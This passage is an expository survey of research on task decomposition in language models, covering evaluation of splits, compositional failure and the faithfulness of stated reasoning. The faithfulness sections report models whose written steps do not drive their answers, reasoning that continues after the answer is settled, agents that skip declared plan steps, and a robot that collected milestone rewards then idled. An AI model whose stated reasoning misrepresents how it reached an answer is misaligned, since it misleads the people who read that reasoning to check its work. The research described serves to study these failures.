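All of these systems need a formal statement of the theorem, and Lean can't check whether that statement matches the intended one. Chen and colleagues found that, for some open problems posed by Paul Erdős, their system had proved only a trivial or simplified version because the formal statement was wrong. Li and colleagues' counterexample search refuted 47 of the 427 benchmark theorems themselves. Gödel's Poetry can start from a theorem in plain English, but it relies on a language model to judge whether the formal version has the same meaning.

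Most tasks have no formal statement. No program can confirm that a wedding will take place if every step of the plan succeeds, and a step such as "choose a venue" can't be tested on random inputs.

Lemmas are also easier to separate than most subtasks. A lemma's statement has to include everything it assumes, so if a sketch leaves out a necessary assumption, either Lean reports an error or the lemma can't be proved. Any correct proof of the lemma will do, whereas only one of the two correct times for Alice to meet Charlie left her time to meet Bob.

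Some ordinary tasks could be stated formally. For the stationery order, someone could define the correct total, including the 10% discount, and Lean would then reject a split that ignored the discount. But whoever writes the definition has to notice the discount, and a model that missed it when splitting the task may also miss it when writing the definition.

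## Running the subtasks: what outcomes reveal about the decomposition

Outside formal mathematics, researchers can rarely prove that a set of subtasks is sufficient, but they can run the subtasks and check the final answer. Because that answer also depends on the executor and on how the results are recombined, it is a poor measure of the decomposition alone.

In the stationery order, scoring by the final answer can give full marks to a bad decomposition and none to a good one. One decomposer leaves out the discount, but the executor that adds up the prices is given the whole order, applies the discount and correctly answers $20.70. Another decomposer includes the discount, but its executor calculates 5 × 3 as 18 instead of 15 and answers $23.40.

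One way to separate execution errors from other errors is to replace the executor's results with correct ones. If the final answer is still wrong, the fault lies in the split or the recombination. Lean's `sorry` similarly lets a proof be checked as if its unproved subgoals had been proved. Another method is to swap one component at a time, for example by giving the same executor subtasks from two different decomposers. The evaluation also needs a baseline that has the same resources but doesn't split the task, because splitting usually means more model calls, and extra calls can raise a score even if the subtasks are useless.

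### Task, aggregator and model fidelity

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes the first remedy in a formula. The paper's system cuts a long text into chunks, worker models act as executors by answering a question about each chunk, and a manager model recombines the replies.

The formula compares four scores:

| Score | Workers' replies | Manager |
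|---|---|---|
| *S*₀ | None (this is the score of the correct answer) | None |
| *S*₁ | Perfect | Best possible |
| *S*₂ | Perfect | Actual |
| *S*₃ | Actual | Actual |

A "perfect" reply is the best one the worker's instructions allow, so if a worker is told to return one number per chunk, even a perfect reply contains only one number for that chunk.

The system keeps a share *S*₃/*S*₀ of the ideal score, which Xu and colleagues call its fidelity. Multiplying and dividing by *S*₁ and *S*₂ gives

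*S*₃/*S*₀ = (*S*₁/*S*₀) · (*S*₂/*S*₁) · (*S*₃/*S*₂)

The three factors are *task fidelity*, *aggregator fidelity* and *model fidelity*. Task fidelity is low if the split loses information that even the best manager would need. Aggregator fidelity is low if the actual manager combines good replies badly, and model fidelity is low if the workers make mistakes.

Suppose the four scores are 1, 0.9, 0.72 and 0.54. The fidelities are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, and their product is 0.54. The workers lose the most, so better workers would help more than a better split. The three losses can be added if they are expressed as logarithms. Adding the percentage losses is nearly right when all three fidelities are close to 1, but here it would give 10% + 20% + 25% = 55%, while the true loss is 46%.

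The formula is always true because the middle terms cancel, so it is informative only once someone measures the scores. *S*₁ is especially hard to measure because nobody has the best possible manager. Xu and colleagues couldn't observe the fidelities directly, so they inferred which loss was largest by varying the chunk size.

### The second-smallest number

One of their tasks is to find a number by its rank, such as the second smallest in a long list. Suppose the first chunk is 1, 2, 9 and the second is 3, 4, 5. The correct answer is 2.

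In the obvious split, each worker finds the second-smallest number in its chunk. The workers correctly return 2 and 4. The manager then takes the second smallest of these and answers 4, which is wrong.

A manager that took the smallest reply would get the correct answer, 2, but only by luck. If the 3 in the second chunk were a 0, the replies would still be 2 and 4, but the correct answer would be 1. No manager can get both lists right from the same two replies, so the replies must lack information the manager needs, which is a loss of task fidelity.

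Asking each worker for the two smallest numbers in its chunk solves the problem. The replies are 1, 2 and 3, 4, and the second smallest of these is 2. This works for any list, because each of the two smallest numbers overall must be among the two smallest in its own chunk.

Xu and colleagues had a planner model write the instructions for the workers and the manager, and the planner made this change. On the number task and a set of multiple-choice questions, its instructions led to better results than simple ones that gave each worker the original question. They count this as an improvement in aggregation, but by their own definitions some of it is probably an improvement in task fidelity, because the new instructions change what the workers report.

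### Which tasks lost most from splitting

Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on texts of 128,000 tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The scores are accuracies, except that free-form questions use F1 and summaries use ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | Whole text at once | Chunks of 1,000 tokens | Best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value stored under a key | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
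| Find a number by rank | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Free-form questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell most on the last task, by more than three quarters with small chunks. The model reads a script in which one character's name is hidden and has to identify the character from how the others talk to and about them. The clues are spread across the script, and this was the only task on which no chunk size beat reading the whole text. When the task is to look up a key, by contrast, one chunk contains the entire answer.

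The last column slightly overstates performance because it uses the best of seven chunk sizes, chosen after the results were known. But in a separate test on free-form questions and summaries, trying each size on only five documents was enough to find the best size or one nearly as good.

Most of the gains come from shorter inputs rather than from a clever split. In the number task, GPT-4o was right 33% of the time when it read the whole list. The weaker GPT-4o mini was right 11% of the time on the whole list but up to 55% of the time on chunks. Xu and colleagues prove that splitting eventually does better if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text while the loss per chunk stays bounded. These models date from 2024, and the length at which splitting starts to help has probably increased since then.

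### ExeDec with and without its subgoals

When decomposition improves results, the gain may come from the extra model calls, just as it may come from shorter inputs. *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) tested this on ExeDec, a system that writes programs from examples of inputs and outputs. One of ExeDec's two models, the subgoal model, predicts what the next step should produce. The other, the synthesiser, writes a one-function program to produce it. ExeDec then runs the program, updates the task with the result and repeats.

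In one task, the program had to turn [42, −48] into [42, 42]. A single function that keeps a running maximum would have been enough. The subgoal model instead predicted [−48, 42] as the next step, so the synthesiser sorted the list. The second subgoal was also wrong, but the synthesiser's next program still produced [42, 42], so the task counts as solved in a final score.

Zenkner and colleagues then removed the subgoal model. Their version, REGISM, uses the same synthesiser but gives it the final output as its target at every step. REGISM calls the synthesiser once for each subtask in ExeDec's decomposition, so any advantage ExeDec has can't come just from making more calls.

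On list-manipulation tasks, REGISM clearly beat a single call to the synthesiser. On average it was only slightly worse than ExeDec, except on tasks that needed more steps than those in training, where ExeDec was much better. ExeDec was also better at combining types of function that had appeared only separately in training. In other categories, ExeDec's subgoals made little difference or lowered performance.

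Zenkner and colleagues conclude that ExeDec succeeds mainly because of repeated calls. That fits the average result, but the subgoals did help on longer tasks and new combinations, where one would most expect decomposition to help. REGISM also depends partly on the decomposer, because it takes its number of steps from ExeDec.

ExeDec's subgoals matched those of the reference program in most of the string tasks it solved, but in most of the list tasks it solved, both the subgoals and the program were different. The different subgoals aren't necessarily bad, since a list task usually has many valid solutions. But if a subgoal model's predictions often differ from the reference and add little to the score, the model is probably not what solves the task.

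### The choice of baseline

A decomposition can look excellent or useless depending on the baseline. Liu and colleagues, who compared six methods with GPT-4o mini, provide a clear example. Plan-and-execute writes a plan and then carries it out in separate calls, and one version also draws up a dependency graph. The table shows scores out of 100 on two sets of mathematics problems, a task that requires writing a story around the answers to five trivia questions, and HotpotQA:

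| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Trivia story | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 17.1 | 46.5 | 60.3 |
| Chain of thought | 93.5 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 63.2 |
| Plan-and-execute | 92.5 | 52.1 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| Plan-and-execute with a graph | 90.8 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

On GSM8K, plan-and-execute scores 60 points higher than answering directly but one point lower than chain of thought. Nearly all the benefit comes from letting the model reason before answering, which doesn't require separate subtasks.

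Across all the tests, the version with a graph averaged 3.8 points more than chain of thought. That lead comes almost entirely from the trivia stories, where each question is a separate task. The graph version also used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods. On the five-question stories, plain plan-and-execute used about ten times as many tokens as the single-call method that used the most. The six methods don't include chain of thought with a matching number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from the extra tokens.

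Liu and colleagues responded with a system that first decides whether to split the question. A model reads the question and picks one of the six methods. After that method produces an answer, a model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system switches to another method, up to three times, moving from direct answers to single-call methods and then to methods with several calls.

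About 85% of the final answers came from single-call methods. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and on HotpotQA, the system scored close to the best method with about a quarter of the average token cost. The table shows what happened on HumanEval without each part:

| Version | Score | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.6 | 846 |
| Always starts with a direct answer | 86.6 | 542 |
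| Starts with a random method | 87.2 | 2,782 |
| No confidence check | 86.0 | 753 |

The selector mainly saves tokens, since a random start uses more than three times as many and lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points. The confidence check matters slightly more for accuracy. Always using the interleaved method would have scored higher than the system, at 89.9, so the system's advantage is that it uses fewer tokens.

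Splitting the task also brings no clear gain when models judge text. *SESSE* (2026) describes a method that replaces one overall judgement of two responses with many small questions, each answered "A", "B" or "not applicable". The questions come from an analysis of the judge's past errors. On the RewardBench benchmark, capable judges were not significantly more or less accurate with this method than when they reasoned about the responses as a whole. One configuration of SESSE needs about 282 model calls per example, so too little computation can't explain why accuracy didn't improve.

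SESSE did worse on code and reasoning, mainly because small questions can't establish whether a program compiles or a derivation is correct. Each question may have a sensible answer, but the questions together don't cover what makes one response better. The separate votes can still help explain why a judge preferred a response, which a single verdict doesn't.

### Changing the decomposer or the executor

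Liu and colleagues tested all nine decomposer-executor pairings of three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on MATH and found that a larger executor helps more than a larger decomposer. They therefore recommend prioritizing a strong executor and using a decomposer that only needs to follow instructions well.

That advice may not hold for other tasks. A strong executor can solve many school mathematics problems whatever the plan, so a bad plan may have little effect on the score. In Goedel-Code-Prover's proof search, by contrast, the two components mattered about equally.

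Some of the decomposers' failures also came from writing plans in an invalid format, which is unrelated to the quality of the split. The two smaller models often made this mistake. Versions trained to reason at length made it less often, except at 14 billion parameters, where the reasoning version made it more often. Swapping decomposers can therefore measure how well a model follows a format as well as how well it divides a problem.

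*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) swapped the decomposer in a system that trains robots on simulated kitchen tasks. A language model splits each task into milestones. To pack a lunch, for example, the robot must open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and close the box. It earns a reward for each milestone only after completing the earlier ones, so it gets no reward for closing an empty box.

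The trained robot completed 49.1% of its attempts with milestones from Claude Opus 4.8 and 45.7% with milestones from the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, under the same training settings. Almost all of the loss came from the longest tasks, where success fell from 37.6% to 31.2%. The small model's milestones did slightly better on tasks of medium length. The overall difference is larger than the variation of about one point between repeated tests of one trained robot, but separate training runs may vary more. Both sets of milestones led to higher success than the best competing training method, which reached 41.5%.

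The number of milestones affected success more than which model wrote them. The success rate rose from 40.2% with no milestones to 50.4% with an average of five per task, then fell to 37.6% with 52, which was lower than with none.

Yin and colleagues tested whether success fell because the task was divided too finely. Adding milestones also raises the total reward, so they capped the total in the version with 14 milestones. Success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, recovering more than half of the loss since the peak. Much of the loss therefore came from how training rewarded the milestones, not from where they divided the task. In some attempts, the robot collected the milestone rewards and then stood idle until time ran out.

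### When the parts succeed and the whole fails

An executor that can do every subtask may still fail at the whole task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with operations on lists and other data structures. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a chained task, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 from that list and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

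Training one copy of a small model on single steps made it better at those steps but little or no better at chains of steps, while training another copy on chains made it better at both. The contrast was greatest on a task that required merging separate branches of work. All the models could do the task's single steps almost perfectly, yet the score of the copy trained on single steps fell to nearly zero on the whole task as the task grew longer.

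Both copies had the same number of training steps, but the second copy got more practice because each chain contains several operations. The extra practice can't explain the result on the merging task, because the first copy had already mastered the single operations. In a small trial with software tools, practice on single calls also transferred poorly to requests that needed several calls.

Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the whole task fails about 18% of the time. A chain can also lead to situations that rarely occur when a model practises single steps. He and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound:

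*P*(failure) ≤ *C* · ε

Here ε is the average error rate on single steps, and *C* measures how well the practice covers what happens in a chain:

*C* = the largest value, over all situations *s*, of Σₜ μₜ(*s*) / *q*(*s*)

*q*(*s*) is how often situation *s* occurs during practice, and μₜ(*s*) is how often it occurs at step *t* of a chain that has gone well so far. If practice matches the chains, *C* equals the number of steps. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 20%, close to the 18% above. But if a situation makes up 10% of cases at every step and only 1% of practice, *C* is at least 20 × 0.1/0.01 = 200, and the bound is at least 200%, which guarantees nothing.

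Accuracy on single steps is an even weaker guide to accuracy on whole tasks when the tasks branch. When two steps are ready at once, the model has to choose between them. It never faces that choice in single-step practice, so it could still fail even if its accuracy on single steps is perfect. Inferring accuracy on steps from accuracy on whole tasks is easier because every chain begins with a single step. If a mistake on that step always ruins the result, a model that rarely fails on chains must rarely fail on their first steps.

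Models can do worse on tasks when they are combined, even if the tasks are unrelated. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several in the same prompt. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven points. They measured single-question accuracy in fresh runs, so the drop isn't just the result of selecting questions the model had answered correctly by luck.

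The tested models spent less reasoning on each question as the number of questions grew. Reasoning per question was roughly proportional to *k*ᵐ, where *k* is the number of questions and *m* was typically about −0.54. With ten questions, each therefore got about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The models could still answer questions that needed little reasoning, but they often failed those that needed a lot. A given model tended to fail the same questions whatever the size of the group, while different models mostly failed different ones.

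This matters for any system that works through all its subtasks in a single call. A wrong answer may come from hurried reasoning even if the split is sound and the model can do every part. Running the subtasks in separate calls would help distinguish hurried reasoning from a bad split or a subtask the model can't do, as long as each call receives the context it needs. For strong models, the effect may be small when there are only a few subtasks. With six questions per prompt, not selected for being easy, Opus 5's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

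## Testing whether the model uses the parts it names

A model can write a sound decomposition, solve every part correctly and still reach its final answer some other way. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model got its answer. Faithfulness is a separate question from whether the decomposition fits the problem.

In the stationery order, a model could write a correct decomposition without using it, or use a spurious one. Suppose a model correctly writes that the pens cost $8, the notebooks $15, the total is $23 and the discounted price is $20.70. To test whether it uses these steps, someone changes the notebooks' cost in its text to $25, deletes everything after that and lets the model continue. If the model uses the new cost, the total should be $33 and the answer $29.70. If it still answers $20.70, it isn't relying on the edited step and may be working out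 the price from the question. Another model leaves out the discount and answers $23, then answers $33 after the same edit, so its answer depends on its decomposition even though the decomposition is spurious.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. The weaker requires only that the answer agree with the written steps. The stronger requires that the answer still follow from the steps after someone changes them. The model that sticks to $20.70 meets only the weaker standard.

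### Sub-questions in separate contexts

*Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, tests whether splitting a question makes a model's reasoning more faithful. It compares three methods, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. One of the questions was "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?"

- With **chain of thought**, the model reasons step by step in ordinary prose and then answers.
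- With **chain-of-thought decomposition**, it asks itself when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004), then answers yes, all in one context.
- With **factored decomposition**, it writes the same sub-questions but answers each in a new context that doesn't contain the original question. If a sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer first. Finally, it sees the original question again, together with all the sub-questions and their answers.

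The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and three kinds of test. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning short at each step and checked whether the model already gave its usual answer. The score is higher if the model needs more of its reasoning. In the corruption test, the model inserted a mistake into one step, rewrote the later steps to follow from it and answered again. In the bias tests, the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. The researchers never saw the model mention these cues in its reasoning, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the cue influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

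| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the answer to every example is "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

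Factored decomposition had the best faithfulness scores but was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. Writing sub-questions in a single context made the answer about three times as sensitive to mistakes, but also made the model more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Using separate contexts reduced the suggestion's influence, as the researchers had expected.

The decompositions were generally sensible, but answering the sub-questions in separate contexts exposed some bad ones. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, then repeated it instead of adding the missing context. In other cases, the answers to the sub-questions supported more than one choice. The model could still pick the right one, but its reasoning didn't explain how it had ruled out the others.

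Even with separate contexts, a misleading detail can affect which sub-questions the model asks, because the model reads the whole question when it chooses them. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, which also tests factored decomposition on newer models. One of their questions asks which of two panelists knew her material, and mentions that one uses a wheelchair. They measured the correlation between how much each detail affected the answer and how often the model cited it. Factored decomposition raised this correlation from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma 4 12B, but the margins of error overlap. The method didn't reduce the number of details that influenced Qwen's answers without being cited. Deleting uncited details from the question and asking again cut that number from 12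 to 6.

### Editing a rubric

The corruption test in the Anthropic study counts any change of answer, even if the new answer doesn't follow from the altered steps. A stricter test needs tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from the parts, so that each edit has only one correct result. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used four such tasks:

| Benchmark | Task | What the model writes first | Edit |
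|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | A rubric of true-or-false items | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC | Check a claim | A checklist of answers to yes-or-no questions | Flip answers |
| TabFact | Check a statement about a table | A formal query | Change a column or operator |
| CRUXEval | Predict a program's output | The variables' values at each step | Change a value |

Somov and colleagues edited the rubric, checklist, query or list of values that the model had written, and left the task unchanged. If the original was right, they changed it to imply a different answer (a *counterfactual* edit). If it was wrong, they replaced it with the right one (a *correction*). They presented the edited version as the model's own text, so the model only had to add the final answer.

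One chemistry question required students to explain why removing each further electron from silicon takes more energy. The rubric has eight items, and the grade is the number marked true. For one student's answer, Qwen3 8B correctly marked seven items true and gave a 7. The researchers then changed the item on whether the student had explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy from true to false. That left six true items, and the model gave the correct grade of 6. If it had repeated the 7, it would have either failed to use the edited item or miscounted.

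Another student's answer deserved only two true items, but the model gave it a 6. When the researchers supplied the correct rubric, the model gave a 2, as it should. They write that the model's original rubric supported the 6, but only four of its items are marked true:

| Rubric | Items marked true | Grade that must follow | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student, model's own | 7 | 7 | 7 |
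| First student, one item flipped | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second student, model's own | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Second student, corrected | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second case, the model followed the corrected rubric but not its own. The study's main measure would catch this, because it requires agreement both before and after the edit. Let *m* be what the model writes first, *C* the rule and *y* the model's answer, with a star for the versions after the edit:

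*F*ID = share of cases where *y* = *C*(*m*)

*F*Strong = share of cases where *y* = *C*(*m*) and *y*\* = *C*(*m*\*)

Twelve models from four families took the test, ranging from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. These are the averages across all twelve:

| Benchmark | *F*ID | *F*Strong |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 23% |

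The small gap on TabFact doesn't show that the models used their queries, since their answers seldom matched even their own queries. The largest gap for any single model was on CRUXEval, where Qwen3 235B fell from 74% to 16%. It could probably work out the output from the program without the edited values. On RiceChem, where the grade depends on adding up the rubric, the same model fell only from 83% to 70%.

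Models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues conclude that disrupting a right answer is easier than repairing a wrong one. However, corrections apply only where the model had already made a mistake, so those cases may be harder.

### Letting a tool apply the rule

A model may also fail because it can't apply the rule, for instance by miscounting the true items. Somov and colleagues therefore had eight of the models pass the rubric, checklist, query or list of values to a program that computed the answer. In most cases, the gap between *F*ID and *F*Strong fell below three points. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, with gaps of 26 and 18 points.

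They take this as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty applying the rule. But the tool also makes the parts harder to bypass, because the program that counts the rubric items doesn't receive the student's answer. The model only has to copy its rubric correctly. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show whether the tool helped by applying the rule or by preventing bypassing. On CRUXEval, Somov and colleagues themselves attribute the larger Qwen models' failures to bypassing.

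The tool also didn't make the answers more accurate overall. Average accuracy rose from 28% to 29% on RiceChem but fell from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. Badly formed tool calls may explain some of the drops. But if the answer depends entirely on the parts, any mistake in them carries over to the answer. A model that bypasses a bad checklist may do better, and on AVeriTeC the models averaged 82% when they didn't write a checklist.

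A stronger prompt, which told Qwen3 8B to treat the edited text as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", raised *F*Strong from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but lowered it from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edit raised *F*Strong to 73% on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left *F*Strong at 29%, so a model can become much more accurate without relying more on its checklist.

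### What an edit can and cannot prove

If editing a written part changes the answer to the one the edited part implies, that part can influence the answer. This doesn't prove that the model used the part in the original run. It may have worked out the answer separately and followed the text only when the two disagreed. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the edit, corrected it, or failed to apply the rule that links the part to the answer.

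The result also depends on what the edit changes. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026), one model writes a plan for another to follow. Changing the plan's numbers lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while giving it a plausible but wrong strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3. A test that changed only the numbers would have understated the plan's effect.

Researchers can test the internal process more directly by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small models invented facts that linked made-up names. The models had to follow two to six links and write down each name they reached. The researchers also ran a version with one fact changed so that one step produced a different name. They then copied the activations for that name into the original run, leaving the visible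 text unchanged, and checked whether the final answer switched to the one that followed from the new name.

With Qwen3-4B, the answer switched in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put the activations in a random place. Editing the written name instead switched 88.2% of answers, so they conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness. Part of the difference may come from their method, though, because only 83% of answers switched even when they changed the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of answers that switched fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six, so its written steps mattered less on longer problems.

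### Reasoning models

The newest models usually reason at length before they answer, and several 2026 studies test whether they use that reasoning. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning. A case counts as faithful if the argument changes the model's reasoning or answer and the model explains any change of position. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 28%.

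Failures were most common in code and mathematics, where a model often dropped the planted argument and answered correctly without mentioning the change. The answer is still useful, but the reasoning misleads anyone who reads it to check it. The study also counts a model as failing if it openly rejects the argument and returns to its original position, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. The 49.7% is therefore not the share of cases in which models ignored their own reasoning.

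Training seems to affect faithfulness. For two small models, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% and from 61% to 51%. Han and colleagues suggest this is because the rewards depend mostly on the final answer and its format. They couldn't test closed models as reliably, because users often can't edit those models' reasoning.

Other studies look at when a model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b long before it was apparent from the text, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens on such questions and 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that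 models often settle on an answer in a single step, and later steps don't change that answer's probability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (not the group behind Goedel-Code-Prover), replaced the text of such late steps, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

These studies examined free-form reasoning rather than explicit lists of subtasks. If their findings also apply to decompositions, a model given an easy task may keep listing and solving subtasks after it has settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues found more evidence of genuine reasoning on hard questions.

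### Plans that agents don't follow

With agents, researchers can compare a plan directly with the actions that follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agents carried out every checkable step in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs. They did so less often when the plan was long. This standard is strict, since an agent fails it even by skipping a step for a good reason.

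An agent can also be influenced by a step it doesn't carry out. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standard plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Removing a step from the plan lowered the success rate even when the agent usually skipped that step.

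## Templates that fix how a task is split

The four-step plan that Liu, Dehghan and colleagues gave their coding agents is a decomposition template. Templates range from loose ones that only prescribe the form of the answer to strict ones that set every step in advance. A template can rule out some mismatches before any executor starts work, but it can also force the wrong structure on a task its designers didn't foresee.

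### Fields for dependencies

The framework described in *EffGen* uses a loose template. It first estimates how complex a request is and asks the model to split it only if the estimate is high. For tasks with a natural order, the prompt asks for two to five subtasks in JSON, a common format for structured data. Each subtask needs a description, an expected output and several other fields, including `depends_on`, which lists the subtasks whose results it uses. A shortened entry for the stationery order might be:

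```
{"id": "st_3", "description": "add the prices and apply the discount",
 "depends_on": ["st_1", "st_2"]}
```

A program can check that every subtask listed in `depends_on` exists and that the dependencies don't form a loop, but it can't check whether the list is correct. An empty list is valid JSON even when two subtasks are wrongly treated as independent, like the separate searches for a discount on the pens and on the notebooks.

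EffGen's prompt for parallel tasks has no dependency field and includes the instruction "Subtasks should not depend on each other". The framework picks this prompt after a separate analysis of the request has found no dependencies. If that analysis misses one, the model has nowhere to record it. The sequential strategy links all the subtasks in one chain, so unrelated steps may have to wait for each other. A third prompt allows a mixture of parallel and sequential subtasks.

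Removing decomposition from EffGen lowered its average score on 13 benchmarks by 3.3 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 5.5 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. These drops measure the benefit of splitting tasks, not of the template's fields.

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested an output format more directly, on a system that turns English requests into operations on a 3D scene. In one condition, the prompt listed the available operations and the names of the scene's parts. In another, the model's answer also had to follow a JSON schema. The table shows the share of 88 test cases that each model got right:

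| Model | Ordinary prompt | With JSON schema |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 71% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 83% |

One point is roughly one test case, so the two smaller drops may be due to chance, but the schema helped none of the four models. A format can also distort the dependencies. Qwen3-8B, for instance, copied the structure of an example in its instructions.

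### A menu of strategies

Goedel-Code-Prover's prompt suggests four ways to split a theorem:

- **Structural:** follow the form of the goal. To prove "*P* and *Q*", for example, make *P* one lemma and *Q* another.
- **Induction:** prove the first case, then prove that each case implies the next.
- **Rewrite chain:** to prove *A* = *D*, prove *A* = *B*, *B* = *C* and *C* = *D*.
- **Case analysis:** write one lemma for each case, such as each branch of an "if" in the program.

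At least two of these templates work for the theorem that *n*(*n* + 1) is always even. A case analysis has one lemma for even *n* and one for odd *n*. An induction has one lemma that 0 × 1 is even and another that if *n*(*n* + 1) is even, so is (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2). The second lemma holds because the two products differ by 2(*n* + 1).

Each strategy has its own way to recombine the parts, so a model that fills in the whole pattern correctly can't leave a gap between the lemmas and the theorem. But the model can still cover only even *n*, put a false equation in the middle of a chain, or choose an induction whose second lemma is as hard as the theorem.

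The prompt also doesn't forbid other strategies, which is probably wise. The system's proof for the program that finds the number occurring once includes a lemma that two ways of counting a number's occurrences in a list always agree. The main proof and another lemma both use this fact, but none of the four patterns would obviously produce it by splitting the goal.

Li and colleagues don't report a test of Goedel-Code-Prover without the menu. Even with the menu, the system had to reject about half of its splits. The procedure as a whole does help models without special training. The open model gpt-oss-120b proved 20.1% of the Verina problems when it wrote whole proofs and 44.9% when it used the procedure. That gain also reflects Lean's checks, the system's score for splits and a search with many more steps, so the menu's share is unknown.

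### Workflows written by people

Gowda also tested a much stricter template. Every request in the 3D system involves choosing which parts of the scene to change, which operation to apply and which values to use. In the strict version, an ordinary program makes the first two choices whenever the request is unambiguous. The model receives those choices as fixed and supplies the values. For a request such as "move the lamp up by two metres", the program would find the lamp and the "move" operation, and the model would work out the distance and direction.

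The table compares the ordinary prompt with this workflow for five of the nine models:

| Model | Choosing parts | Choosing the operation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 5% → 91% | 9% → 86% | 27% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 45% → 91% | 95% → 86% | 77% → 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% → 91% | 100% → 86% | 84% → 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% → 91% | 95% → 86% | 81% → 89% |
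| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% → 91% | 100% → 86% | 89% → 90% |

With the ordinary prompt, 51 of the smallest model's 88 answers contained no readable operation. With the workflow, every answer contained one, and the average length fell from 1,385 tokens to 26.

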